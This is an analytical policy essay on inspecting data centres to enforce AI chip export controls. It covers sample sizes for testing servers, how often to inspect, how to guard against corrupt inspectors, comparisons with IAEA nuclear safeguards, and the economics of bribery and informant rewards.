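Counting every server in a hall is quick, and it will reveal empty racks. Testing every server is slow, so the inspector tests a sample. If a share $f$ of the servers are fake, the chance that a randomly chosen one is genuine is $1-f$, and the chance that $n$ of them are all genuine is about $(1-f)^n$. To find at least one fake with confidence $C$, the inspector needs

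$$n=\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-f)}.$$

For a 95% chance of finding at least one fake, the formula gives 29 tests if 10% of the servers are fake and 299 if 1% are. If each test takes ten minutes, an illustrative figure, 29 tests take about five hours and 299 take about 50. The formula assumes a large site. A small one needs slightly fewer tests, such as 25 when 10 of its 100 servers are fake.

The formula also assumes that the test detects every fake in the sample. *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality* (2022) describes a course that teaches nuclear inspectors how a sampling plan depends on both the chance of selecting a false item and the chance of identifying it. If a test detects only half of the fakes, $f$ in the formula has to be halved, and the samples grow to 59 and 598. If the inspector only reads labels and the smuggler has copied them correctly, the test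 detects none of the fakes, however large the sample.

The sample size depends on how many missing chips would matter. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, faces the same question for uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *IAEA Sampling Plan* explains the agency's method in terms of detection probability and a "significant quantity" of material. For chips, the November rule's threshold of about 750 H100s could serve as a significant quantity. At a site with 10,000 chips in 1,250 servers, 750 chips fill 94 servers, and the inspector would need to test 38 servers.

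An international agreement could set a much lower limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the development of dangerous AI. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. If the chips were H100s, three missing servers would exceed that limit. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of three fakes, inspectors would have to test 789 of the site's 1,250 servers, or nearly two-thirds. The agreement would give inspectors continuous physical access at first, because checking how the chips are used probably requires it.

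### How often to visit

*Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, an IAPS proposal by Grunewald, gives the most useful estimate of how many inspections a regime needs. Private auditors accredited by BIS would visit data centres, count the servers and examine a few chosen at random. About 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, provided auditors visit larger sites more often. This would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005% of what the chips cost. Grunewald regards that figure as an upper bound, because competing auditors would look for cheaper methods. Importers would hire the auditors, which creates a conflict of interest that should be treated as part of the bribery problem.

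The $2.5 million works out to about $3,000 for each of the 840 visits a year. That seems low for a trip abroad and several hours of testing, and it would hardly pay for a sample of 299 servers. But even at an illustrative $10,000 a visit, the inspections would cost only $8.40 per chip per year. Avellar, also writing for IAPS, calls on-site inspections labour-intensive and costly, and would reserve them for high-risk exports. Both views can be right if the constraint is the number of inspectors. The visits cost little compared with the chips, but 840 a year would be nearly half as many as BIS made worldwide for all products in fiscal 2025.

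Audits can have a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip but a much lower chance at some sites. Suppose 950,000 chips are in 95 large data centres and another 50,000 are in 500 small ones with 100 chips each. If auditors divide 70 monthly visits in proportion to the number of chips, each large site has a 70% chance of a visit in any month and each small site has a 0.7% chance. Over six months, a large site is almost certain to get a visit, but a small one has only a 4% chance. If every visit to a site with missing chips detects the diversion, the chance of detection averaged over all the chips is still 95%.

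A smuggler who understands this will spread chips over many small sites. A minimum rate of visits for every site, however small, would counter this. One guaranteed visit a year to each of the 500 small sites would add about 38 visits a month and raise the total by more than half. The regime could reduce the number of extra visits by concentrating on small sites that are new or whose owners control others nearby.

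### When the inspector is dishonest

A dishonest inspector can warn the smuggler, skip the test or leave a discrepancy out of the report. If software selects the sample of chips to test and the chips send their signed answers straight to the registry, the inspector cannot fake a successful test, but can still misreport what was in the rack or blame an incomplete test on a power failure.

An illustrative calculation shows how much the chance of detection depends on which inspectors are assigned to which sites. A 95% chance of detection over six months implies a chance of about 39% each month if the months are independent, because $1-0.61^6$ is about 95%. The calculation assumes that 20% of inspectors are corrupt and never report anything, that honest inspectors are as effective as before, and that a pair needs only one honest member to be as effective. It also assumes that the members of a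 pair are corrupt independently of each other and that, except where stated, the smuggler cannot influence assignments.

| Arrangement | Chance of detection within six months |
|---|---:|
| All inspectors honest | 95% |
| 20% corrupt, reassigned at random every month | 90% |
| 20% corrupt, each site keeps its inspector | 76% |
| 20% corrupt, smuggler chooses a site with a corrupt one | Nearly 0% |
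| 20% corrupt, random pairs every month | 94% |

With random reassignment, the monthly chance of detection falls from 39% to 31%, but a smuggler who gets a corrupt inspector in March will probably get an honest one by June. With permanent assignments, a fifth of the sites have a corrupt inspector every month, so inspecting those sites for longer does not help. If smugglers can find out which inspector covers which site, they will put the chips where a corrupt one works.

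BIS has had too few people in Southeast Asia and Australasia to assign inspectors at random. According to Grunewald, one export control officer covers the whole region. Special agents and visiting teams also make checks, but otherwise the same officer would always inspect the Malaysian data centre. The administration has requested 40 more officers abroad, who would therefore make corruption harder as well as increase the number of visits.

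Random pairs need roughly twice the labour, or about $5 million a year per million chips at IAPS's rate. The same money could pay for twice as many visits by single inspectors. If those visits were also random and independent, the chance of detection within six months would rise to about 99%, so on these assumptions pairs are the worse use of extra inspectors. But the calculation leaves out that a corrupt inspector working alone can clear a suspicious site and close the case, or plant evidence against an honest company. A partner would see either. The best arrangement is probably to send one inspector on routine visits and a random pair whenever the inspection report could settle a serious alarm.

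Whoever draws up the schedule could defeat all of this by assigning corrupt inspectors to the sites with violations to hide. To guard against this, three separate offices can each choose a secret number and give the others a cryptographic fingerprint of it before anyone reveals a number. Software then adds the revealed numbers and uses the total to assign inspectors. As long as at least one office chooses its number at random and all three reveal theirs, no office can predict or control the result. The regime should treat a refusal to reveal a number as attempted fraud, since the last office to reveal can work out the assignments first and might withhold its number to block them.

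Inspectors should also learn their destination as late as travel allows, because random assignment gives little protection if a corrupt clerk can sell the schedule a month ahead. A back-check, which is a separate inspection by other people, can catch what random assignment and late notice miss. Its deterrent effect depends on how inspectors are paid and punished.

### What nuclear inspection offers

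For decades, nuclear inspectors have dealt with states that might cheat. According to the American Nuclear Society, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites in 2024, and more than 900 people work on these safeguards. At IAPS's inspection rate, 3.6 million chips would need as many visits as the IAEA made worldwide that year. Chip inspections would be simpler, but a regime covering the world's AI chips would still need a large organisation.

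Nuclear inspectors announce some visits in advance. In 2025 the IAEA told Iran that it would continue to give notice of inspections at sites that military attacks had not damaged (IAEA, 2025). Inspectors also travel "sometimes at a moment's notice" (IAEA Bulletin, 2022). Notice makes sense when inspectors need the operator to prepare materials for measurement. The chip regime could announce one thorough visit a year and make all the others short and unannounced.

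The speed of detection matters as well as surprise. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month, while IAPS's estimate for chips uses six months. Raising the one-month chance of detection from 39% to 95% would take about six times as many visits and cost about $15 million a year per million chips. That is probably excessive for ordinary smuggling, because a stolen chip causes harm gradually, as people use it. It might be reasonable for an agreement meant to prevent a single large training run that could finish within a few months.

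Seals and cameras extend an inspection beyond the day of the visit. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container but does not prevent it. Seals suit crated servers much better than working ones, where technicians would keep breaking them to replace faulty chips. Nobody needs to open the crates, and the chips inside cannot answer location checks. After testing a server, the inspector would seal its crate, and the next inspector would only need to examine the seal. Two people should jointly keep the unused seals, since a corrupt inspector with a spare could reseal an empty crate.

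Scher and Thiergart propose that international inspectors count the chips in each data centre and install security cameras, mainly to make sure declared chips do not leave. They point out that governments could start this immediately, while location checks built into chips probably need better protection against tampering first. Cameras at the exits and loading bays would show hardware leaving without filming what customers do inside. Each camera should sign its footage with its own key, so an intruder on the network cannot substitute a synthetic recording. Someone could still point the camera at a screen playing fake footage, so inspectors need to check the camera's position and surroundings when they visit.

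Inspections depend on records as much as on equipment. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of the agency's tools and attributes much of its success to comparing what states declare with what inspectors find and with other material, such as news and trade data. One tool is an itemised list of all the nuclear material at a site. Krawec thinks a similar inventory of data-centre hardware is sound in principle but unlikely soon, because no international body has the power to demand it. A BIS registry could fill part of that gap for exported chips.

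Chips are easier to verify than nuclear material in some ways. They come in whole units with serial numbers, so an inspector who finds 9,840 chips instead of 10,000 doesn't have to allow for measurement error. A chip can also prove its identity by signing a message. The United Nations (2025) adds that computing resources are measurable and that only a few companies have enough of them to matter.

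In other ways chips are harder to inspect than nuclear material. Nuclear inspectors take environmental samples because work with uranium and plutonium can leave traces long after the material has gone, but removing a rack of servers leaves nothing comparable. Nuclear material also gives off radiation that instruments can measure from outside a container, while inspectors have to open a crate to tell whether it holds working chips or scrap. And a forbidden customer can use a chip over the internet without moving it, which an inspection would miss, as a location check does.

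### What inspections cost

Getting inspectors into a site may be a bigger problem than paying their fees. Operators restrict entry to their halls to protect customers, and a shared data centre may contain locked areas belonging to several companies. If an unannounced inspector has to wait two days for a pass, the host gets two days' notice. The regime could have operators approve a pool of inspectors in advance, but an opponent could use the list to choose whom to bribe, so the pool should be large.

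Most tests need little downtime because a server can sign a message while running. Opening a server takes it out of service, but two hours of downtime cost the owner only about $32 at the illustrative rental price. The loss is much larger if the server is part of a training job that uses the whole site. Stopping 10,000 chips for half an hour would cost $10,000. To avoid most of that loss, the inspector could seal the chosen server and wait to open it until the job next saves its progress. The seal would keep the host from swapping the hardware in the meantime.

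Governments can refuse to let inspectors in. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024) reports that China had allowed no BIS checks for more than two years when BIS changed its policy in 2022. The new policy let BIS move a company from its Unverified List to its Entity List if a check did not take place within 60 days. The Unverified List names firms BIS has been unable to check, and the Entity List imposes tougher trade restrictions. BIS completed more than 130 checks in China over the following year. The inspector general's figures likewise show that post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal 2022 to 238 in fiscal 2023. The threat of losing American goods evidently secured access. But 60 days is ample time to prepare a warehouse for inspection, so these checks were better suited to finding companies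 that did not exist than companies that were ready to deceive inspectors.

Buyers can consent to inspections in advance. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, approved foreign companies may receive certain goods without a separate licence for each shipment, and BIS considers whether they have agreed to on-site reviews. A similar condition on chip sales would make it hard for a buyer to object when an inspector arrived. It would not bind the host government, which could still deny the inspector a visa. A crisis can end access even where a treaty guarantees it. The IAEA had to suspend all inspection work in Iran after the attacks of June 2025 (IAEA, 2025).

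Inspectors may also learn trade secrets, such as how a company cools or connects its servers. Scher and colleagues accept leaks of sensitive information as a risk of their proposal, and host governments will worry that some inspectors are spies. The regime could forbid personal phones and give inspectors a device that records only chip identities, signatures and test results. The operator should be able to examine a random device from the same batch beforehand, but not the one the inspector will use, since someone could tamper with it during the examination.

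Rotating inspectors also means losing local knowledge. Someone who has visited a Malaysian data centre for three years knows the language, the landlord and how loud the hall usually is, and may notice at once that half of it is quiet, while a newcomer from another region might miss this. The regime could keep a local adviser who briefs each inspector but has no say in the rating. A corrupt adviser could still mislead newcomers, so inspectors should write down what they see before they hear the briefing.

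## Bribery: the price of an auditor and how to raise it

The calculations about dishonest inspectors assumed that 20% of them were corrupt. The real share depends on how much smugglers offer and what an inspector would lose by accepting. A tracking regime cannot control the offer, but it can influence what an inspector would lose and the chance of getting caught.

### The price of one official

Economists usually trace the standard model of bribery to Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*. A government sets its officials' wages, knowing that each of them could take a bribe and has some chance of getting caught. In the simplest version, an official who cares only about money refuses a bribe $b$ when

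$$b<pL,$$

where $p$ is the chance of exposure and $L$ is what exposure would cost the official in salary, pension, fines and prison time, all valued in money. The product $pL$ is the official's price.

Suppose a corrupt inspector has a 10% chance of being caught and would lose $3 million if she were. Her expected loss, and so her price, is $300,000. A smuggler who expects to make $30 million on a $300 million shipment could pay 100 times that.

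Penalties and wages cannot close a gap of that size. Even if exposure were certain, the inspector's price would rise only to $3 million. With a 10% chance of exposure, she would need to have $300 million to lose for her price to match the smuggler's profit, and a court cannot take money she doesn't have. A high salary gives her more to lose only by the amount it exceeds what her next best job pays. With 20 years left until retirement, she would need to earn $15 million a year more than in that job. Paying that premium to 11 export control officers would cost $165 million a year, more than half of the administration's budget request for all BIS enforcement.

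In Becker and Stigler's model, the government can recover the cost of high wages by charging officials an entrance fee. A private audit firm could similarly post a deposit, say $20 million, that it would forfeit if one of its auditors took a bribe. The firm would then have a good reason to watch its staff. But the auditor who took the bribe wouldn't lose the deposit, and small firms could not afford one.

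Harsher penalties for smuggling itself may also deter less than expected. In *Corruption and Optimal Law Enforcement*, Polinsky and Shavell point out that an offender who can bribe his way out pays the bribe instead of the larger penalty, which weakens deterrence. They add that raising the penalty for the original offence may not make up for this. They still think punishing bribery can be worthwhile even when the state cannot stop it, because the offender then pays the bribe and also risks punishment for it.

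A government backing the smuggler can change both sides of the inequality. It may value the chips at far more than their market price, so the $30 million profit no longer limits what it will offer. It can also promise the official a comfortable life beyond the reach of American courts. If that promise cuts the official's cost of exposure from $3 million to $1 million, the bribe needed falls to $100,000.

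The first bribe also makes later ones cheaper, because the briber can threaten to reveal it. A regime could weaken this threat by letting officials keep their jobs if they report a first payment within, say, 30 days. Some would take the money and report it only when they feared discovery, so to keep their jobs they should also have to hand over the money and whatever they know about the briber.

### Buying the whole pool

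Assigning inspectors at random shortly before a visit improves detection when some inspectors are corrupt, and it also makes bribery harder. If software picks one inspector from a pool of 50 on the morning of the visit, a smuggler who has bribed one of them can expect to get that inspector on only one visit in 50. To be sure of getting a bribed inspector, he must bribe all 50. At $300,000 each, that costs $15 million, which still leaves him half his profit.

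The risk of being reported is a much bigger obstacle to bribing 50 inspectors than the money. If each has an independent 20% chance of reporting the approach, the chance that none of them does is $0.8^{50}$, or about 0.001%. If the smuggler approaches fewer inspectors, the one who comes will probably not be one he bribed. His best choice is to approach four or five. Even if everyone who stays silent also takes the money, there is only a 3.3% chance that nobody reports him and the software picks an inspector he bribed.

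These figures rely heavily on the assumption that inspectors decide independently whether to report, which is doubtful. Inspectors in one office have the same managers, and they all know what happened to the last colleague who complained. If there is a 5% chance that nobody in the office reports anything anymore, the chance that every approach goes unreported is at least 5%, about 3,500 times the earlier figure. Smugglers also word their offers to be easy to explain away, such as an invitation to dinner or an offer of consulting work, and perhaps only 2% of inspectors would report one. With 50 such approaches, the chance that nobody reports is 36%.

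Supervisors can measure how often inspectors report bribe offers by arranging sham ones. Inspectors who know that an offer may be a test have an extra reason to report it. But sham offers can damage trust in an office if staff feel entrapped, so supervisors should announce the practice in advance and not dismiss someone for failing to report a single ambiguous offer.

A smuggler could bribe the official who controls inspectors' assignments for perhaps $300,000, instead of bribing the pool of inspectors for $15 million. If three offices jointly generate the random draw, as proposed for inspections, corrupting one of them is no longer enough to control the result. But a clerk who books the flights could still sell the destination, and a supervisor could still close the file. Defeating the regime costs only as much as bribing the cheapest group of people who can do it together, so raising inspectors'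 pay doesn't help once that group includes no inspectors.

The smuggler can also wait and make an offer to whichever inspector turns up. He then approaches only one person, who on the same assumption has an 80% chance of keeping quiet. A report is probably more likely than that assumption implies, because he has no time to learn about a stranger's debts or loyalties, but such offers remain the main weakness of random assignment. They are a strong reason to have the chips send their signed answers straight to the registry, so that the inspector has less to sell.

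Whether a smuggler risks offering a bribe depends largely on what he would lose if somebody reported him. Suppose he has bought servers for $270 million, expects to sell them for $300 million, and approaches an official while the servers are still in a warehouse that the police can search. Ignoring the bribe, he breaks even at a 10% chance of a report, because $0.1\times270=0.9\times30$. At a 20% chance, he loses money on average even if he approaches only one official. He can limit the risk by sending smaller loads or by approaching officials only after the servers have gone. A government is harder to deter. If it pays $300 million for chips that it values at $600 million, it would accept up to a 50% chance of losing them.

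### When auditor and importer both gain from a lie

Bribery can begin even if no smuggler seeks out a corruptible official. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) models a three-level organisation with a principal, a supervisor and an agent, which for chips could be BIS, an auditor and an importer. The supervisor can see things about the agent's work that the principal cannot. If secret payments are impossible, the principal can pay the supervisor a fixed wage. The supervisor then has no reason to lie, and the principal can reward or punish the agent based on the supervisor's report.

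Secret payments can ruin this arrangement. In Tirole's example, a supervisor checks a sample of a worker's pieces and can always report fewer faulty ones than she found. If the principal penalises the worker for faults, the supervisor and the worker can gain by hiding them and share the gain. The reports then become worthless, and the principal might as well not employ a supervisor.

An importer with missing servers could bribe the auditor not to report them. Suppose an honest report would cost the importer $50 million in penalties and earn the auditor a $1 million bonus. Any secret payment between $1 million and $50 million leaves both of them better off than the honest report. A larger bonus narrows that range, but closing it would mean paying the auditor as much as the importer stands to lose.

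Tirole notes that supervisors are not useless in general. The extreme result holds only when the principal has no other evidence of quality. If a later outcome reveals part of the truth, the principal can tie the supervisor's pay to that outcome. BIS could hold back a third of each audit fee for two years, and keep that money if a chip the auditor had certified at one site turned out to have been elsewhere that day. Electricity records could also serve as evidence. Honest auditors would want a higher fee to make up for the delay.

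Tirole expects most secret transfers to take forms other than money. An investigator who checks only bank accounts may therefore miss a bribe such as a job for the auditor's son. Tirole also argues that long relationships make such deals easier to enforce, because each side can return the favour later. That is a good reason to rotate auditors, even though rotation loses local knowledge.

Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, added a second auditor to a similar model. A company's internal auditor costs nothing but may collude with the manager, while an external auditor costs money and never colludes. They showed that the best contract may send in the external auditor at random. They also found that the harshest possible punishment for the manager is not the best one, because a harsher punishment raises the bribe he is willing to offer and therefore the cost of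 keeping the auditor honest.

Kofman and Lawarree's later paper, *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (1996), explains why it may be too expensive to prevent every bribe. The principal cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones, so it has to reward both for refusing bribes. Suppose 5 of 100 auditors are dishonest and would each need an extra $300,000 to refuse (invented figures). Paying all 100 that amount comes to $30 million, or $6 million for each auditor whose behaviour changes. It could be cheaper to tolerate a few corrupt auditors and rely on other checks to find the missing chips. But dishonest auditors weaken deterrence, and a smuggler who can identify them will take all his business to them.

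The assumption that external auditors never collude is reasonable for a company's accounts but weak against a foreign intelligence service. Randomly timed external audits still help. Suppose an audit follows 20% of inspections and always exposes a false report. The bribed inspector's chance of exposure then rises from 10% to 28%, and the bribe she would demand rises from $300,000 to $840,000, which is still small beside a $30 million profit. The more important effect is on the smuggler, who now has a one-in-five chance of losing everything after he has paid.

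### Back-checks in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has tested these ideas on real auditors. From 1996, its more polluting factories had to choose and pay a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial, run with the regulator, at 473 plants, about half of which stayed under the old rules.

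At the other plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the rate of these unannounced back-checks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees (about $1,050) per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000 ($700).

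The old system was corrupt, although it had safeguards on paper. The regulator could strike off dishonest auditors, and no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but back-checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit that should have cost roughly 40,000, which suggests that some auditors skipped some measurements.

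The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so we cannot tell from the trial how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support one another. Without back-checks, a factory could outbid the higher fee with a secret payment, and a lenient auditor would still attract customers if assignment weren't random. A randomly chosen auditor may also skip the work if the fee doesn't cover it. They also cite Di Tella and Schargrodsky, who found that higher wages reduced corruption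 in hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires only when the chance of an audit was fairly high. This is consistent with the basic model, in which having a lot to lose deters only people who think they might be caught.

This evidence is about as strong as can be expected for ordinary commercial conflicts of interest, though it comes from one industry in one state. It applies less well to a state-backed briber. The plants were small and medium-sized, each with less than about $2 million in capital, and could hardly have offered an auditor $300,000. They also had limited means to corrupt the colleges. An intelligence service would target the back-checkers next, so the regime should choose them late and at random too, and not show them the first inspector's report.

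Back-checks would be more precise for chips than for pollution. Emissions vary from day to day, so a modest difference between two readings proves little, whereas two inspectors who count servers should get the same number. But servers can be moved within an hour of the first inspection, so a corrupt inspector could claim that the racks had been full when she saw them. A back-check after two days would be better than one after ten, the median delay in Gujarat, because it would make that claim less plausible.

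Supervisors could also plant discrepancies to test inspectors. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical paper by Rahman, who proposes that a principal secretly change something and see whether the agent reports it. With the operator's consent, a supervisor could put a wrongly labelled server in a rack before an inspection. An inspector who doesn't report it has either missed it or chosen to ignore it, and several such failures would justify an investigation.

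### Road audits in Indonesia

More auditing does not help if the auditors can be bribed. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested auditing in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. Before construction began, Olken told officials in 283 of the villages that central government auditors would definitely come. The other villages had the usual audit chance of about 4%. To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads, estimated each road's actual cost, and compared it with what the village claimed to have spent.

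The certainty of an audit reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. Olken calculated that the savings justified the cost of the audits, even in a highly corrupt setting. But almost 20% of spending was still missing in the audited villages. The auditors mostly found faulty procedures and seldom proof of theft. Project officials also gave more jobs to their relatives when they expected an audit, which suggests that some switched to corruption that auditors were less likely to punish.

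A state-backed smuggler would switch methods more readily than a village official, for example by renting computing power instead of moving chips. The Indonesian result therefore gives reason to hope that audits can reduce ordinary corruption, but also reason to worry that determined opponents will get around them. Chip inspectors do have an advantage over the road auditors, because a rack of servers that won't switch on is harder to pass off as a procedural fault.

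### Auditors whom importers would hire

Grunewald's proposal for private export auditors would give BIS some of the powers that Gujarat's regulator had. BIS would approve each firm's audit plan and could penalise firms that failed to carry it out. But the importer would choose and hire the auditor, as the factories did in Gujarat. Grunewald expects competition to produce cheaper and better ways of detecting diversion, but in Gujarat it pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing one honestly. Importers who want a lenient auditor would create the same pressure, and honest importers who just want a low price would add to it.

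The remedy is to keep the private auditors but stop importers from choosing them. Importers would pay a fixed fee into a central fund, software would assign the audit firm, and the fund would pay a different firm to back-check 20% of visits. At the inspection rate Grunewald recommends, that means 168 back-checks a year for every million chips. At $10,000 each, the illustrative price used for inspections, they would cost $1.68 per chip per year.

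Some conflicts of interest would remain after this change. Grunewald suggests that the big accounting firms, testing companies such as SGS, or manufacturers could do the audits. An accounting firm might also sell tax advice to the importer it inspects, and the importer can legally reward leniency with a profitable contract. BIS could bar audit firms from doing other business with an importer for several years before and after auditing it. Manufacturers should not audit their own customers, since they profit from selling them more chips.

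Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that three BIS staff could start the programme in two to five months and that 6 to 14 could run it. These officials would decide which firms may work and whether their plans are good enough, so they would be worth bribing too. Two of them should have to approve each decision.

The rules for such a profession are still unsettled. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026), a consultancy's white paper, proposes making third-party oversight a regular part of AI exports, scaled to the risk. The firm is already a Commerce Department-approved consultant for part of the Shaheen III supercomputer in Saudi Arabia, and it discloses its interest in the proposal. The paper leaves open how to handle accreditation, conflicts of interest and liability. The Commerce Department should settle these questions before the industry grows large enough to lobby against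 strict rules.

### Outbidding the smuggler for information

Even if a smuggler bribes the inspector, other people who know about the smuggling can still report it. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, aims to encourage such reports. Informants would receive 10 to 30% of any penalty resulting from their report, along with confidentiality and protection against retaliation (Grunewald, 2025, *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*). Violators' penalties would fund the programme.

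BIS can impose civil penalties of up to twice the value of a transaction. On a $300 million shipment that is $600 million, so an informant could receive at least $60 million. If an insider thinks she has only a 10% chance of being paid, reporting is worth $6 million to her, and her price for silence rises from $300,000 to $6.3 million. Bribing five such people would cost $31.5 million, more than the smuggler's whole profit. Rewards could therefore make bribery unprofitable where wages and penalties cannot, because the smuggler's cost rises with every person who knows.

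They might also reach people nobody thought to bribe. In the earlier example of 100 workers staging a fake warehouse, raising each worker's chance of reporting from 1% to 3% would raise the chance of at least one report from 63% to 95%.

The bill is modelled on a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The programme pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties they help the SEC to impose. Congress created it in 2010, and by June 2025 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion, which implies penalties of roughly $7 billion to $22 billion. In one case, three insiders at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million after the bank paid $415 million for misusing customers' cash. Grunewald says that researchers have not studied the programme's effect on lawbreaking enough, but that existing work suggests it has reduced fraud in financial reports and deterred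 insider trading.

Large rewards for informants are harder to fund in chip smuggling cases, because many resellers are small foreign companies that could not pay a large penalty, and BIS may need a foreign government's help to collect anything. The shell company in the Houston case had almost no assets. In the median year since 1996, penalties for export violations totalled about $13 million, adjusted for inflation, so a 30% share would leave less than $4 million for all informants together. Grunewald expects the programme to work best against companies with a substantial American presence, such as Super Micro or TSMC.

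BIS could make the reward less dependent on the violator's ability to pay by also paying informants for recovered chips. At the illustrative price of $50,000 per chip, a tip that led to the seizure of 100 chips would recover $5 million worth of hardware, which would more than cover a $500,000 reward. A warehouse worker in Malaysia may find $500,000 within a year more persuasive than a small chance of $60 million after a decade. Grunewald also stresses the need for quick decisions, because slow ones have weakened other reward programmes.

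Informants need a channel that their bosses do not control. The SEC's programme encourages people to raise concerns inside the company first, which is sensible when the managers are honest. But at Super Micro, one of the alleged conspirators was a co-founder who sat on the board. In an Indonesian experiment, Olken gave villagers anonymous comment forms about road projects, and the forms reduced missing spending only when schools distributed them without involving the village government. A chip regime should likewise accept reports directly from informants, in local languages, and publicise the reward where servers are stored and repacked.

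Money may not be enough for someone within reach of a government that backs the smuggling. A $60 million reward is of little use to a person whose relatives cannot leave the country, and a large unexplained payment could identify the informant. The tracking regime would have to offer some of these people resettlement, or accept that they will stay silent.

BIS should reward inspectors for reporting bribes. If it matched the amount offered, an inspector who reported a $300,000 bribe would gain as much as one who took it, without the risk of prison. Inspectors could abuse this by inventing an offer or framing an honest company, so BIS should pay only for reports backed by evidence such as a recording or the money itself.

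### The people with cheap access

Bribery in chip tracking may start with someone much less senior than an inspector. In May 2025 the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had paid customer-support workers outside the United States to copy the records of about 70,000 customers. The records included names, addresses and images of identity documents, which the criminals used to impersonate Coinbase and trick customers into handing over money. The criminals demanded $20 million to keep quiet. Coinbase refused and offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to their arrest and conviction.

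The company estimated that the affair would cost it between $180 million and $400 million. The support workers could not have stolen customers' money directly, but their access was valuable because of what outsiders could do with the data. In the months before the ransom demand, Coinbase had caught some of them through its monitoring, looking at records without a business reason, and had dismissed them. It concluded that the incidents belonged to one campaign only after it received the demand.

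A chip registry would have similar staff, who reset passwords, answer questions from data centres and book inspectors' travel. Suppose one of them earns $6,000 a year and would lose two years' wages if caught. With a 10% chance of exposure, a bribe of $1,200 would cover the expected loss. Doubling the salary would raise that to $2,400 under the same assumptions, which is still too little to deter a serious opponent.

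Reducing what a bribe can buy makes more sense. The registry could restrict support staff most tightly, letting them open a customer's record only while that customer has an active request and hiding serial numbers and inspection dates. A bribed worker could then sell a few records a day instead of the whole customer list, though customers would wait longer when a question needed a more senior employee. Because one case of improper access may be part of a group, investigators should also check immediately for others who had contact with the same people or searched for the same customers.

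### What it costs to raise the price

Rewards will attract false and worthless tips. If BIS received 1,000 a year and spent ten hours on each, the work would occupy about six full-time staff at an overloaded agency. The SEC makes informants swear that their information is true and bans people who file frivolous reports. These rules discourage cranks but would not stop a foreign government, which could supply false names and new informants. Grunewald argues that staging a violation to collect the reward rarely pays, because the penalty is larger than the reward. An employee could still profit by causing her employer to break the rules and then reporting it, though Grunewald knows of no such case in comparable programmes.

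Paying auditors more is affordable if the aim is competent work rather than matching the smuggler's offer. In Gujarat, the fixed fee was nearly twice what plants had been paying, but that was only about $420 more per audit. For a million chips, doubling the fee for 840 inspections a year from $5,000 to $10,000 would add $4.2 million a year. These prices are illustrative, but even if they were badly wrong, the cost would be tiny compared with the chips' value.

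Late assignment slows inspections. An auditor who learns the destination that morning may lack a visa or be a day's flight away, so the draw should include only people who can get there. The regime must also keep someone in reserve in case the chosen auditor is ill or has a conflict of interest. One reserve for each of 840 visits, at an illustrative $1,000 a day, adds $840,000 a year. After a serious alarm at a site, waiting two days for a random auditor may give the smuggler time to refill the racks, so it may be better to send the nearest inspector at once and a random one afterwards.

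A shortage of auditors would be the most damaging problem, because a small pool is cheap to bribe. For a million chips, the 840 inspections and 168 back-checks add up to 1,008 visits a year. Seven full-time auditors could do them all at the rate estimated for BIS's officers, about 147 checks a year each, but this most efficient workforce would be much too small to be safe. Bribing all seven would cost a smuggler $2.1 million, and there would be a 21% chance that none of them reported him, compared with 0.001% for a pool of 50.

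The regime could train 50 part-time auditors who each make about 20 visits a year. That costs more in training and background checks, and some of the auditors' other employers may do business with chip importers. New auditors would also make more honest mistakes, which would show up in back-checks as false reports. Tying pay to accuracy too early could drive away the people the regime most needs, so the first year's results should be used for training and not to set pay, much as they were in Gujarat.

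## Insiders who act from conviction

Higher pay, deposits and rewards for informants influence people who care about money. Other insiders help smugglers, publish secret records or disable a safeguard because they think it is right. The simple model of bribery compares a bribe $b$ with $pL$, the official's expected loss from exposure. If she also values the act itself at $v$, she refuses only when

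$$b+v<pL.$$

If $pL$ is $300,000, as in the earlier example, an engineer who would give up $400,000 to end what she sees as an injustice needs no bribe. She may never have spoken to an outsider. A bribed clerk needs the diversion to stay hidden, but an engineer who wants to reveal a secret programme may plan to announce her own part in it, in which case better detection won't deter her.

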